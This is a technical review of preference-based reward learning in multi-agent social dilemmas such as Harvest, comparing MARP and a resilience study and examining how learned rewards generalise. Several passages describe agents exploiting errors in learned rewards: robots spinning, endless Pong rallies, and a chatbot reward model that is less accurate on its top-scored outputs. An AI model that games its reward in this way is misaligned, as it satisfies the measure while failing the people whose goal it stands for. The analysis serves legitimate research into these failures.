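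A useful control would be to train MARP with equal, proportional and softmax weights, using the same random seeds and total weight per batch. It would compare the social metrics the agents achieve, since loss values are not comparable across weightings. A fourth run with equal weights but no near-ties would show whether any benefit comes from emphasising large gaps or just from ignoring pairs decided by chance. Until someone runs this test, equal weights are the safer default for a new metric, because the loss then depends only on how the metric ranks outcomes and no single pair can dominate a batch.

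## Training agents while the reward model is still learning

MARP's agents start training before the reward model is finished, and their new behaviour provides the next comparisons for training it. Christiano and colleagues tested a simpler approach, fitting the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training. The model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies of the same few moves. The early comparisons probably contained nothing like these rallies, so the reward model had not learned to score them low.

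### MARP's loop and its settings

Caftory and colleagues use the same settings for every social metric. The reward model starts learning after 50 warm-up episodes, which give 1,225 different pairs to compare. With only a few episodes, it would fit accidental differences between them. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model for 200 passes over the data before the agent began to learn, because rewards from an untrained model might lead the agent to a bad policy that it could never unlearn. MARP's published settings don't specify whether its agents train during the warm-up, when their rewards would come from a random network.

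After the warm-up, the reward model takes 50 gradient steps for every 1,000 steps of play. If each gradient step samples a new batch of 64 pairs, that makes 3,200 draws. Frequent updates give the agents less time to exploit an error in the reward, but they also raise the risk of overfitting early on, when there are only about 1,250 pairs and the model trains on each one two or three times. Its learning rate is a third of the one for the policies, which limits this overfitting.

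The buffer holds up to 5,000 episodes and guards against forgetting. Once the agents have learned to avoid lone apples, their recent episodes contain few lone-apple meals, so comparisons among those episodes provide little evidence for the penalty. The reward model could then lose the penalty as other parts of the network change, and the agents would start eating lone apples again. Old episodes keep examples of both behaviours in the data, but they also slow the model's response to new behaviour. If the program draws pairs at random, the newest episode appears in about 125 of the 3,200 pairs just after the warm-up, but in only one or two once the buffer is full. A new way of exploiting the reward could therefore go uncorrected for many episodes.

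Each of the five agents runs independent PPO, which means that it trains its own policy and treats the others as part of the environment. After every 512 steps, it compares how well each action turned out with what it expected. The difference is the advantage $A$. If $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

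$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where clip replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. If an action with a probability of 0.10 turned out well, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further benefit in that update. About two such updates take place between changes to the reward model, so a bad reward has limited time to distort a policy before the next correction.

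PPO also gives agents a bonus for varied actions, whose weight in MARP falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This keeps agents trying alternatives early in training and lets them settle on a policy later. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust this bonus in their robotics experiments, because a changing reward can leave an agent with too little exploration. MARP may have the same problem late in training. The bonus is then smallest and the predicted rewards have probably grown, so agents are least likely to try new actions that a corrected reward would favor.

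### How PPO copes with a moving reward

An agent in this loop has to learn while both the other agents and the reward model keep changing. *B-Pref* (2021) explains that Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms to reduce the problem of the changing reward model. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO learns from the current policy's actions and then discards the data, while an off-policy algorithm such as the deep Q-network (DQN) stores old steps and keeps learning from them. If the reward model once gave lone apples a positive reward and now gives them a negative one, the stored steps keep the positive reward unless the software recomputes it.

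Changes in the reward model can also disturb PPO, because each agent trains a critic, a network that predicts the discounted reward still to come. If an update to the reward model adds 0.01 to every step, the correct prediction rises by $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$, where 0.99 is the discount factor. Until the critic catches up, most actions look better than expected, and PPO reinforces whatever the agents were doing. Pairwise comparisons don't determine this added constant. It is harmless if the reward is fixed and all episodes have the same length, but it can disturb learning if it changes during training. Christiano and colleagues counter this drift by normalizing their predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. MARP's list of settings doesn't include this step.

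The critic matters a great deal here because PPO directly credits an action mainly with rewards that arrive soon after it. With MARP's settings, a reward that arrives $k$ steps after an action counts directly towards that action's advantage with a weight of $(0.99\times0.95)^k$, which is about one half after 11 steps and 0.2% after 100. Any later effect reaches the agent only through the critic's predictions. PPO's task is therefore much easier if the reward model penalises overeating when the agent eats rather than when the empty patch comes into view.

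### Results in Harvest

Caftory and colleagues trained groups of five agents and repeated the MARP experiments five times.

| Reward | Algorithm | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per apple eaten | PPO | Over-harvesting, with no recovery |
| 1 per apple eaten | DQN | Over-harvesting, then recovery after many more steps |
| MARP, efficiency, joint-episode | PPO | Escape from over-harvesting |
| MARP, efficiency, local-trajectory | PPO | Escape from over-harvesting, but equality steadily falls |
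| MARP, efficiency × equality, both variants | PPO | A deeper decline at first, then high equality |

Caftory and colleagues say that plain PPO failed in every setting they tried, even with prolonged training, but they show no curve for this baseline. Two other groups found similar failures. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained independent PPO agents on an open version of Harvest, and the average return was only 67 when each agent was rewarded for its own apples. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) started with one agent and added more during training. All five of their runs kept good harvests with two to four agents, and performance collapsed with five to seven. The maps differ, so this threshold may not carry over exactly, but MARP's group of five is large enough that one would expect PPO to struggle, while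 a smaller group might have needed no help.

The fall in equality under the local-trajectory variant is consistent with the goal of efficiency, which doesn't depend on who eats the apples. Caftory and colleagues do not identify a cause. Perolat and colleagues found that inequality rose on maps where agents could keep others out of an area. If agents did that here too, peace should have fallen in the same runs.

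With all three composite goals, under both variants, the metric added to efficiency followed a higher trend than in training on efficiency alone. Caftory and colleagues report no loss of efficiency. If the added metric had made no difference, six independent comparisons would all come out higher by chance only once in 64 times. These six are not fully independent, because each variant's three comparisons share the same efficiency-only runs, and the paper reports no statistical test for them. The pattern is still reasonable evidence that changing the oracle changes the agents' behaviour in the intended direction.

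The equality result is harder to interpret than the others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found high equality under every method it compared in Harvest, and suggests that equality may be easy to achieve there. High equality at the end of a MARP run is therefore weak evidence by itself. Comparing it with the local-trajectory runs on efficiency alone, where equality did fall, is more informative.

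### What the reward model learned about apples

To see what was driving the agents, Caftory and colleagues compared the joint-episode model's predicted rewards in three situations: the agent eats no apple, eats one with no apples next to it, or eats one with apples on all four sides. The model predicted a lower reward for eating a lone apple than for eating one in a cluster. This matches the game's regrowth rule, which nobody had given the model.

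They tested the differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation left over within them. The ratio of the two, $F$, is around 1 when the conditions make no difference. $F$ was above 15 and $p$ below 0.001 for the situation, the stage of training, and the interaction between them. The interaction means that the differences between situations changed as training went on. For the local-trajectory model, only the stage of training had a significant effect, but its agents also stopped over-harvesting.

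So a learned penalty on lone apples can't be the general explanation for MARP's success, if the probe measured both models fairly. But the two models may have been probed in different situations. The joint-episode probe counts the apples next to the one eaten, while Caftory and colleagues describe the local-trajectory probe in terms of the whole observation window, which contains either no other apples or at least four. An apple can have no neighbours even when the window contains many apples. Caftory and colleagues also didn't test the difference between the two models, and a significant effect in one but not the other doesn't establish that they differ.

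If the gap is real, the local-trajectory model may have learned to reward agents for what they see instead of what they eat. Views full of apples are more common in good episodes, so the pairwise loss tends to raise the reward for those views. Suppose the model gives a reward of 0.01 per step for each visible apple. An apple that stays in view for 100 steps is then worth about 0.63 after discounting, and an agent that eats it loses that reward. This could lead agents to eat less even if the model doesn't treat lone apples differently. One could check this by varying the number of visible apples in steps where the agent eats nothing.

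The learned reward may instead have made the agents worse at harvesting. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, agents that still moved almost at random collected nearly as many apples as the group ever would. Any reward that kept agents from becoming expert harvesters could therefore look like a solution to the dilemma. But Caftory and colleagues describe MARP's agents as escaping over-harvesting, and agents in the runs with equality in the goal over-harvested even more at first, so those agents must have learned to harvest at some point. Training another group on a constant reward would show how much of the final score comes from poor harvesting.

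Even the clear result for the joint-episode model has limits. An agent will spare a lone apple only if eating it earns less reward than leaving it. If eating a lone apple merely earns less than eating one from a cluster, agents will eat the clusters first and the lone apples afterwards. The error bars also describe averages over five agents that share one reward network, so agreement among them is little evidence that a second training run would learn the same thing. Caftory and colleagues don't claim that the model finds the correct way to divide a group outcome among individual steps, or that only one such division exists. They also mention that the model gave higher value to non-violent actions under combined goals, but they give no figures.

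### What the comparison with PPO leaves open

The baseline agents each received a reward for their own apples, while MARP's agents received one derived from the group's score. MARP's advantage could therefore come from the change of goal alone. A designer can change the goal from individual harvest to total harvest without a reward model, by rewarding every agent for each apple that anyone eats. This reward matches the efficiency metric exactly and arrives at every step. Caftory and colleagues didn't train any group this way, or directly on any of the other metrics.

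Guo and colleagues provide an indication of how such a control might do. They used reward exchange, in which agent $i$ keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and the rest goes equally to the other $n-1$ agents:

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

They varied how much another agent's apple was worth to an agent compared with an apple of its own. With five agents, a value of 0.5 would mean that each keeps a third of its own reward and gets a sixth of each other agent's. At a value of 1, all agents receive the same reward. The average returns in the open version of Harvest were as follows.

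| Value of another agent's apple | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own apples only) | 67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 21 |
| 1 (common reward) | 420 | 35 |

When agents were rewarded for the total harvest, the same kind of algorithm that fails on individual rewards produced six times the return. These returns aren't directly comparable with MARP's because the maps and rules differ. But the result makes it likely that, when the goal is efficiency, much of MARP's gain over plain PPO would also appear without any preference learning.

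The common reward does less well in some other games. In Clean Up, agents must clean a river before apples grow, and the common reward gave a return of 970, compared with 1,780 when another agent's apple counted half as much as an agent's own. Guo and colleagues explain that a common reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped, and lets lazy agents benefit from the work of others. A reward model that scores each agent's own steps might be more useful in such a game, but Caftory and colleagues tested MARP only in Harvest. They call MARP a proof of concept and acknowledge that Harvest may suit it unusually well, because local actions there have long-lasting consequences, the agents are all alike, and the oracle makes no errors.

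### DQN and the episode buffer

Agents can also recover from over-harvesting without a change to their reward. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the recovery that Perolat and colleagues had seen with DQN agents rewarded only for their own apples. The DQN agents needed many more training steps than PPO-based MARP, but the comparison used a single run of each method, so chance could account for part of the difference. Even many runs of these two methods would not show whether the learning algorithm or the reward made MARP faster, because the methods differ in both.

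The two recoveries may also differ in kind. *Gossip Agents* (2026) notes that the earlier recovery came from excluding competitors, not from voluntary restraint. MARP's composite goals let a designer ask for peace as well.

Caftory and colleagues suggest that memory explains why DQN recovers and PPO doesn't. PPO learns only from fresh episodes, so once all agents are greedy, its data contain only the results of greed, while DQN still learns from older steps. MARP's agents use PPO, but the reward model's buffer may preserve episodes from before the collapse, and training the reward model on these would keep steering the agents back towards cooperation. The buffer's size is consistent with this explanation, because on the schedule of Perolat and colleagues' experiment, a buffer of 5,000 episodes would still hold all the healthy early ones when the recovery began.

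But the common-reward result is evidence against memory being the main explanation. Guo and colleagues' agents used PPO without such a buffer and did well once the reward changed. Willis and colleagues deliberately started with policies already trained on selfish rewards and report that exchanging rewards can move such agents to collective behaviour. The orchard is also full again at the start of every episode, so even greedy PPO agents keep seeing plenty of apples. They still have no selfish reason to spare the apples, and memory alone would not give them one.

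The outside evidence for the buffer explanation is also less relevant than it looks. Caftory and colleagues cite a paper on adding replay to PPO, but the title and authors in their reference list don't match the preprint it points to, which is *Rewarded Region Replay (R3) for Policy Learning with Discrete Action Space* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2024). R3 stores an agent's successful trajectories and trains the policy on them again, leaving out steps that the current policy is much more likely to take than the old one was. It clearly beat PPO in small single-agent grid puzzles, such as finding a key to open a door, where an old success remains a good example. In Harvest, however, a trajectory that once earned many apples may do badly after the other agents have changed. R3 also trains the policy on old data, whereas MARP uses old data only to train the reward model.

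Two further experiments would separate the explanations. The first would run MARP with a buffer of perhaps 100 episodes, which would drop the healthy early episodes soon after the collapse. If the agents then stay greedy, the old episodes matter. The second would train PPO on the common reward with the same five agents and the same map. If that group also avoids over-harvesting, a group-level reward is enough, and the reason to use MARP in Harvest would be goals such as equality and peace, which are harder to write as a per-step reward.

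## Training agents on a reward fixed in advance

A designer can keep the reward from changing during training by finishing the reward model before any agent starts to learn. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did this in their resilience study. They let agents act at random for 500 episodes, ranked the episodes by resilience, fitted a reward function to the ranking and froze it. They then trained agents on that reward with PPO for 500 episodes of 1,000 steps.

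With a frozen reward, each agent's critic has to adapt only to the other agents, and designers can inspect the reward before they use it. They can also fit many versions of the reward to the same 500 episodes. But the reward model never learns from the agents' new behaviour. If agents find a way to earn reward without doing what the designers wanted, as the Pong players in the previous section did, nothing in the procedure corrects it.

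### Two agents and one tree

The agents share an eight-by-eight grid with one tree and 16 apples, and an episode ends early if they eat the last apple. At step 500 of each random episode, a disruption removed apples with a fixed probability but always left at least one.

Unlike in MARP, both the agents and the reward function observe the full state of the grid. The learned reward $\hat R(s)$ depends only on that state $s$, so both agents receive the same reward at every step. This gives them feedback throughout the episode, but each has to learn whether its own actions or the other agent's caused a change in reward. That is probably manageable with two agents but would be harder with twelve.

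The study's 27 configurations cover three forms of reward function: a weighted sum of hand-made features, a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and a neural network. Each form has six versions fitted with the hinge loss and three with the Bradley-Terry loss. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried the learned reward both alone and in a hybrid with an individual reward for eating apples. In general form, the hybrid reward for agent $i$ is

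$$r^i_t=\hat R(s_t)+\lambda\,c^i_t,$$

where $c^i_t$ is the number of apples the agent eats at step $t$ and $\lambda$ sets how much its own harvest counts.

The average level of the learned reward matters a great deal in this game because eating the last apple ends the episode. If $\lambda=1$ and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that eats the last apple gains 1 and gives up all later rewards. If the learned reward averages 0.02 per step, its discounted sum over a long future is $0.02/(1-0.99)=2$, so waiting is better. At 0.005 per step, the sum is only 0.5, and the agent will wait only if it expects to eat enough regrown apples.

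When longer episodes rank higher, the comparisons tend to raise this average, so $\hat R$ may act partly as a bonus for keeping the episode going. Training a group on its own apples plus a small fixed bonus per step would show how much of what the agents learn from $\hat R$ comes from this bonus.

### What random play leaves out

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for a fixed dataset. Agents that learn only from records need enough examples of how the environment responds to their actions. Preference learning also needs compared episodes that differ in every relevant feature, because it estimates rewards from those differences. The agents in the resilience study learn by acting in the environment, so only the second requirement applies there. If the agents crowd together equally often in every random episode,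 the comparisons provide no evidence about whether crowding is good or bad.

In the small grid, random play does seem to include the most important contrast: a ranking of random episodes can compare groups that emptied the tree with groups that didn't. Random agents ate the last apple in 59.8% of episodes, according to *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado* (Chacón Chamorro, 2025), slides for a talk given before the paper appeared.

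A larger grid with four agents was harder, and random agents emptied the orchard in all 50 test episodes. The 400 random episodes used to fit the reward therefore probably included few or no groups that survived for long, and ranking them would mostly have separated early collapses from late ones. Even so, agents trained on the resulting reward avoided collapse in 44 of 50 episodes. In this game, at least, agents trained on a reward fitted to poor play did much better than the examples.

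The same kind of extrapolation can also reward bad outcomes. If random groups do better when more apples remain on the tree, the fitted reward will tend to rise with the number of apples left. A group that leaves the tree untouched and goes hungry would then get the highest reward, but the data contain no such group because random agents always eat some apples.

### Resilient groups that hardly eat

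Several of the Bradley-Terry variants produced a similar outcome. The agents scored high on resilience because they preserved the apples, but ate few of them. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues call these policies "overly conservative".

A loop like MARP's would probably not have fixed the problem. It would have added the cautious episodes to the data, but the oracle would have preferred them because their resilience was high. The problem is at least partly the metric, under which a group that always eats little can score as high as one that eats a lot. The hybrid reward gives agents a reason to eat that the resilience score doesn't provide.

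Earlier work on Harvest had already found that a group score can be high for the wrong outcome. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that total harvest could become very high when one agent never learned to collect apples, because the others had one fewer competitor. The paper excludes such runs from its main results and also reports a score that multiplies total harvest by equality, as MARP's composite goal does.

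Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues dealt with the cautious policies when they chose among the trained groups. They looked for high resilience, a high total reward, few episodes in which agents ate the last apple, and little variation between episodes. They chose a hybrid with hand-made features and a hinge loss. These criteria added a goal that the ranking had left out, which was that the agents should eat well. However, designers who select this way have to train a group on each candidate reward before they can reject it. They could instead multiply resilience by total harvest before ranking the episodes, which would put the goal into the reward itself, but nobody has tested this.

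Choosing the best of many candidates also favours lucky ones. If 27 configurations were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would look about two standard deviations better than average. The later tests reduce this concern because they used new episodes and new kinds of disruption. The larger grid is an even better check because Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues reused the winning configuration there without a new search.

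### Why hand-made features won

The winning reward is a weighted sum of six features that people designed for this game. The features encourage agents to keep away from each other and to stay where apples are plentiful without competing for them. The learning algorithm only has to find the weights, and 500 ranked episodes provide almost 125,000 pairs. The other two forms start from the full state, with no indication of which parts matter. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suspect that these two forms had too little data, and consider them "likely underpowered rather than fundamentally flawed".

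Chacón Chamorro's slides give the share of episodes in which agents ate the last apple. These figures predate the paper, and the table lists them on the assumption that the values in her chart are in the same order as its labels.

| Form of the learned reward | Hinge loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Raw state, linear | 4.2% | 39.5% |
| Neural network | 8.8% | 12.2% |

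Agents with the standard reward of 1 per apple ate the last apple in 28.5% of episodes. The neural rewards were worse than the hand-made ones but still much better than no learned reward. The hinge loss did better for all three forms. If the chart shows the best variant of each loss, as a similar chart in the paper does, the hinge loss had an advantage because its best result came from twice as many variants.

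More data might help the neural network, but a linear reward on the raw state would still be unable to express how close two agents are. It can give a value to each agent's position and to each apple, but closeness depends on both agents' positions together. Agents don't seem to need to keep apart to save the last apple, though, since those trained on the linear reward with the hinge loss saved it in all but 4.2% of episodes.

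The success of the hand-made features makes the method look less automatic, because designers who know that agents should spread out and stay near apples have already done part of the credit assignment. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues respond that the features don't produce good policies by themselves and that the weights still have to come from the ranking. One could measure what the ranking adds by training groups on the same six features with an expert's guesses for the weights.

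### Tests with new disruptions

The main test used 500 episodes of up to 5,000 steps, five times as long as those in training. Each episode had three disruptions: a loss of apples at step 1,250, a temporary slowdown in regrowth from step 2,500, and random movement by one agent from step 3,750 to 3,900. Of these three kinds, the ranked episodes had included only the first.

The experimenters compared the hybrid agents with three baselines: random agents, PPO agents with 1 point per apple, and agents trained with QMIX, an algorithm that trains a team's value estimates together. With 1 point per apple, the QMIX agents drifted to areas without apples, so the experimenters raised the QMIX agents' reward to 10 points per apple.

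The hybrid agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes. They ate more apples and kept episodes going longer than all three baselines, and these differences were statistically significant. Their resilience was significantly higher than that of the random and PPO agents, but not that of the QMIX agents. The QMIX agents ate fewer apples, so a high resilience score again didn't guarantee a good harvest.

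The two hybrid agents also settled into different roles. One ranged widely, while the other stayed near the right-hand edge and harvested there with little movement. The PPO agents crowded into the same corner and competed for the same apples. The features reward agents for keeping apart, so the hybrid agents' division of labour is not strong evidence that they discovered cooperation without help.

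These significance tests compare episodes, and with 500 per method they can establish that one set of trained agents outperforms another. They provide little evidence about how much the result would change if someone trained the agents again.

### Four agents and three trees

The larger test used a 16-by-16 grid with four agents and three trees. A tree disappeared for good once the agents had eaten all its apples, and regrowth could restore only 16 apples in total. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues kept the type of reward and loss that had performed best, but fitted a new reward to 400 random episodes from this grid. The test therefore shows that the procedure works in a second setting, but it doesn't show whether the first reward transfers. Each method played 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, with a disruption at step 300.

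| | Hybrid | PPO, 1 per apple | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 0.274 ± 0.293 |
| Apples eaten | 22.93 ± 4.77 | 16.74 ± 4.50 | 14.51 ± 3.47 |
| Episode length | 1,923 ± 263 | 1,450 ± 625 | 760 ± 361 |
| Episodes in which agents ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The fall from 25 collapses to 6 is far too large to be due to chance. The hybrid agents also had significantly larger harvests and significantly longer episodes than the PPO agents. Dividing the average harvest by the average episode length gives about 11.9 apples per 1,000 steps for the hybrid agents and 11.5 for the PPO agents. Most of the increase in harvest therefore came from keeping the orchard alive longer rather than from harvesting faster.

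The gain in resilience over PPO was not significant. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference of 0.075 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.087. A test would need roughly 500 episodes per method, ten times as many as this one used, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. PPO's score of 0.814 is also odd, because half of its episodes end in collapse. Its undisturbed baseline may often collapse too, which would make the disrupted episodes look normal by comparison.

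### One metric for ranking and judging

The study uses resilience both to rank the training episodes and to judge the trained agents, so the evaluation could be circular. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues argue that there is no "direct circularity" because agents never receive the resilience score during training, only the learned reward, which is a function of the state.

The reply answers one version of the objection. A method should improve the metric it targets, and the agents had no direct access to the score, so an improvement shows that the learned reward captured some of the intended goal. But the reply doesn't address errors in the metric itself. If the resilience metric gives too high a score to groups that hardly eat, agents trained on its rankings learn to be cautious, and the evaluation then counts that caution as success.

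The mistake in the printed resilience formula is probably only a misprint. Chacón Chamorro's slides give a version without the mistake, which divides total performance under disruption by total performance in the baseline. The published averages of 0.8 to 0.9 fit that version.

Gains were weakest on resilience, where circularity alone would predict the largest ones. They were not significant against QMIX in the small grid or against PPO in the large one. The clearest gains were in harvest and survival. These are not fully independent of resilience, whose indicators include apples eaten and apples remaining, and both measures influenced the choice of configuration in the small grid. But the PPO agents in the large grid were rewarded only for their own apples, and they still ate 27% fewer than the hybrid agents.

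## Testing how far a learned reward generalises

A reward model that trained one group of agents well may not be reusable for anything else. A reward model can generalise in at least five ways, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

| Question | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rank unseen episodes correctly? | Compare its totals with the oracle's verdicts on new episodes | Accuracy well below that on the fitting data |
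| Can it train new agents from scratch? | Freeze it and train a new group in the same game | The new group scores lower on φ than the original one |
| Does it hold on new maps, regrowth rates or group sizes? | Freeze it and train a new group in the changed game | A model refitted in that game trains a better group |
| Does it hold with unfamiliar or selfish co-players? | Freeze it and train new agents alongside them | The new agents turn greedy, or the others take nearly everything |
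| Does the method work for another metric? | Change φ, fit a new model and train a new group | The new metric doesn't improve |

Whether a policy copes with new conditions is a separate question from whether the reward model can train agents for them. The designer can test the policy by stopping all learning and putting the trained agents in a new situation, but testing the reward model means freezing it and training new agents from scratch. Agents that have memorised routes around one orchard may fail on a new map even if their reward model would train good harvesters there. Conversely, agents may keep sparing lone apples out of habit even though the reward model no longer penalises eating them.

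MARP addresses only the question about other metrics, and only within Harvest. Caftory and colleagues refitted the reward model for each goal, and each added metric improved. All their goals included efficiency, so a harder test would use peace or equality alone, or another game. Their claim that reward modelling "can be reused across objectives" applies to the method, not to any fitted model. They report no accuracy on held-out episodes, no retraining on a frozen reward, and no tests with new maps or co-players.

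Neither study reports moving a fitted reward model to a new setting. In the resilience study, the experimenters trained new agents from scratch on a frozen reward that they had fitted to random play. They tested the trained policies on new disruptions, and they fitted another reward for the larger grid.

### Accurate rankings can still train greedy agents

Accuracy is easy to measure because the oracle can label any pair of episodes, but the designer has to set aside whole episodes rather than individual pairs. Fifty episodes give 1,225 pairs, and each episode appears in 49 of them. If a random tenth of the pairs goes into the test set, nearly every test episode also appears in the fitting data, so a model that has memorised episodes will look accurate. A more demanding test is to fit the model to the first 1,000 episodes and measure its accuracy on the next 1,000, when the agents behave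 differently.

In a group, a reward model with perfect accuracy can still lead agents to behave badly. Suppose the metric is efficiency and the model predicts a reward of exactly 1 for each apple an agent eats. Summed over all agents, these predictions equal the total harvest, so the model ranks every pair of episodes correctly. But this is the game's original reward, and PPO agents that train on it deplete the orchard. The comparisons constrain only the group's total, while each agent maximises its own part of it. MARP's agents avoided over-harvesting, so their reward models presumably differed from this one, but the joint-episode loss does not guarantee that difference.

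A designer can check for this problem without training agents on the learned reward. The designer replaces one member of a restrained group with a greedy agent, then compares the greedy agent's predicted reward with that of the member it replaced. If the greedy agent gets more, independent learners will tend to become greedy, however well the model ranks episodes. A reward of 1 per apple fails this check in the orchard example from the first section.

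### Rewards that depend on the wrong features

Accurate reward models can also fail with a single agent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used 52,326 comparisons to fit reward models for three simulated robot tasks. They trained robots on the learned rewards and, as a control, on the true rewards, with three random seeds each.

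| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to give a higher reward for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is negative when the spoon is behind the head. Moving the spoon past the mouth then received a higher reward than feeding the person. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, even though the model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data.

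Tien and colleagues also checked whether the training algorithm had caused the failures. They used the learned rewards to score both the failed robots and the successful ones, and the failed robots scored higher in all three tasks. The failures therefore came from errors in the learned rewards, which the robots had optimised well.

Irrelevant inputs were part of the cause. The reward model received the speed of the joints as input, although the true reward for reaching doesn't depend on it. Removing all such inputs drastically improved the robots' performance, and the more of them remained, the worse the robots did. Test accuracy predicted these differences poorly. Some models with over 99% test accuracy produced poor policies, and some changes that raised accuracy made the robots worse.

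A Harvest reward model that receives a raw view of the map has many inputs of this kind. If one corner stays well stocked with apples in good episodes, the model may learn to reward agents for having that corner's walls in view, and agents could collect the reward by standing there. Tien and colleagues report that missing information can make the problem worse, and MARP's reward model never receives the whole map.

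### Training new agents from scratch

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* calls the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and an agent that trains from scratch on the frozen model the relearner. The relearner may perform poorly even if the sampler performs well. While the sampler was learning, the model only had to give useful rewards for the sampler's current behaviour. A relearner starts with clumsy behaviour, which may be rare in the final dataset.

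The experimenters tested this in 2023 on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, using preferences that a program generated from the true reward. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how much it trained between rounds of data collection, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each model. Training the samplers for longer improved their performance but worsened that of the relearners.

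The experimenters suggest that a sampler that improves quickly fills the dataset with clips of good running. In an 8-million-step run, most compared clips had high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the range more evenly. The reward model then gets little evidence about the transition from bad running to good, which every relearner has to make. This remains a hypothesis, and the effect did not clearly appear in the small gridworlds they also tried.

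If the explanation is right, MARP's buffer of past episodes helps, but in a run of more than 5,000 episodes, new episodes replace the clumsy early ones. A designer who wants to reuse the reward model should keep some early episodes permanently.

In one of the gridworlds, some relearners failed for another reason. This gridworld had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one, so samplers collected little data about the outer one. A single reward network sometimes predicted very high rewards in the outer room by accident. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the experimenters averaged the outputs of five networks, each fitted to a different resample of the data, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Separate networks tend to make different errors, so averaging lowers the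 mistakenly high predictions. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so the problem was not visible in their scores.

Retraining a group adds a source of variation that retraining a single agent doesn't, because the new agents learn from one another's behaviour as well as from the reward. Under the same reward model, one group might learn to share the orchard and another to fight over it. The designer therefore needs to train several new groups per reward model to tell whether a bad outcome comes from the reward or from how one group happened to learn. Someone who only wants to use the trained agents together on the same map can keep them and discard the reward model.

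### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training on a learned reward raises the predicted reward but lowers the true score. Training searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, so it also finds behaviour that the model overrates. Suppose 100 ways of playing are equally good, and the model's predicted totals for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The one with the highest predicted total is overrated by about 25 on average, or by about 32 if there are 1,000 ways of playing.

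The reaching robots are an extreme case. Those trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 on it but −42.7 on the true reward. Robots trained on the true reward scored 3.4 on the learned reward and −5.6 on the true one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* cites two related findings from before 2023. In one, more capable agents sometimes did worse on the true goal when they trained on a flawed hand-written reward. In the other, a reward model for chatbots became less accurate on the responses it scored highest.

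A group that shares one reward model may be more prone to over-optimisation, because any agent can learn to exploit the same error. A metric-based oracle makes over-optimisation easy to detect, since the designer can compute φ for every retraining episode with almost no effort and plot it beside the predicted reward. If the predicted reward keeps rising while φ falls, the agents are exploiting an error. With human judges, each new point on the φ curve would require more labelling.

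### Judging a reward model without retraining

Retraining is slow, and its result depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that unstable training can make a good reward look bad. It adds that a bad reward can look good because agents exploit it, though this is mainly a danger if the evaluator scores the agents with the learned reward instead of the true goal.

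Several existing measures, including EPIC, DARD and STARC, avoid retraining by comparing the learned reward with the true one. They remove differences that don't affect which policy is best, then measure what remains. Equality in Harvest has no true per-step reward to compare with. For efficiency, the obvious candidate is a reward of 1 per apple, so a model that matched it perfectly would get the best possible score but train greedy agents.

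Wang and colleagues propose a measure that needs only comparisons of runs, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It works as follows.

1. Collect pairs of runs in which the better run comes from an expert policy and the worse one from a weaker policy.
2. Use the expert's runs to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert.
3. Train a policy $\pi_1$ to imitate the weaker runs, and move it towards the expert in small steps:

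$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_k}[Q(s,a')]}{\alpha}\right).$$

4. Run all the policies and rank them by their total reward under the model being tested.
5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies arose. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The update makes an action more likely if it is better than the policy's average choice, and $\alpha$ controls the step size. Wang and colleagues prove that each policy is better than the one before if the updates are exact.

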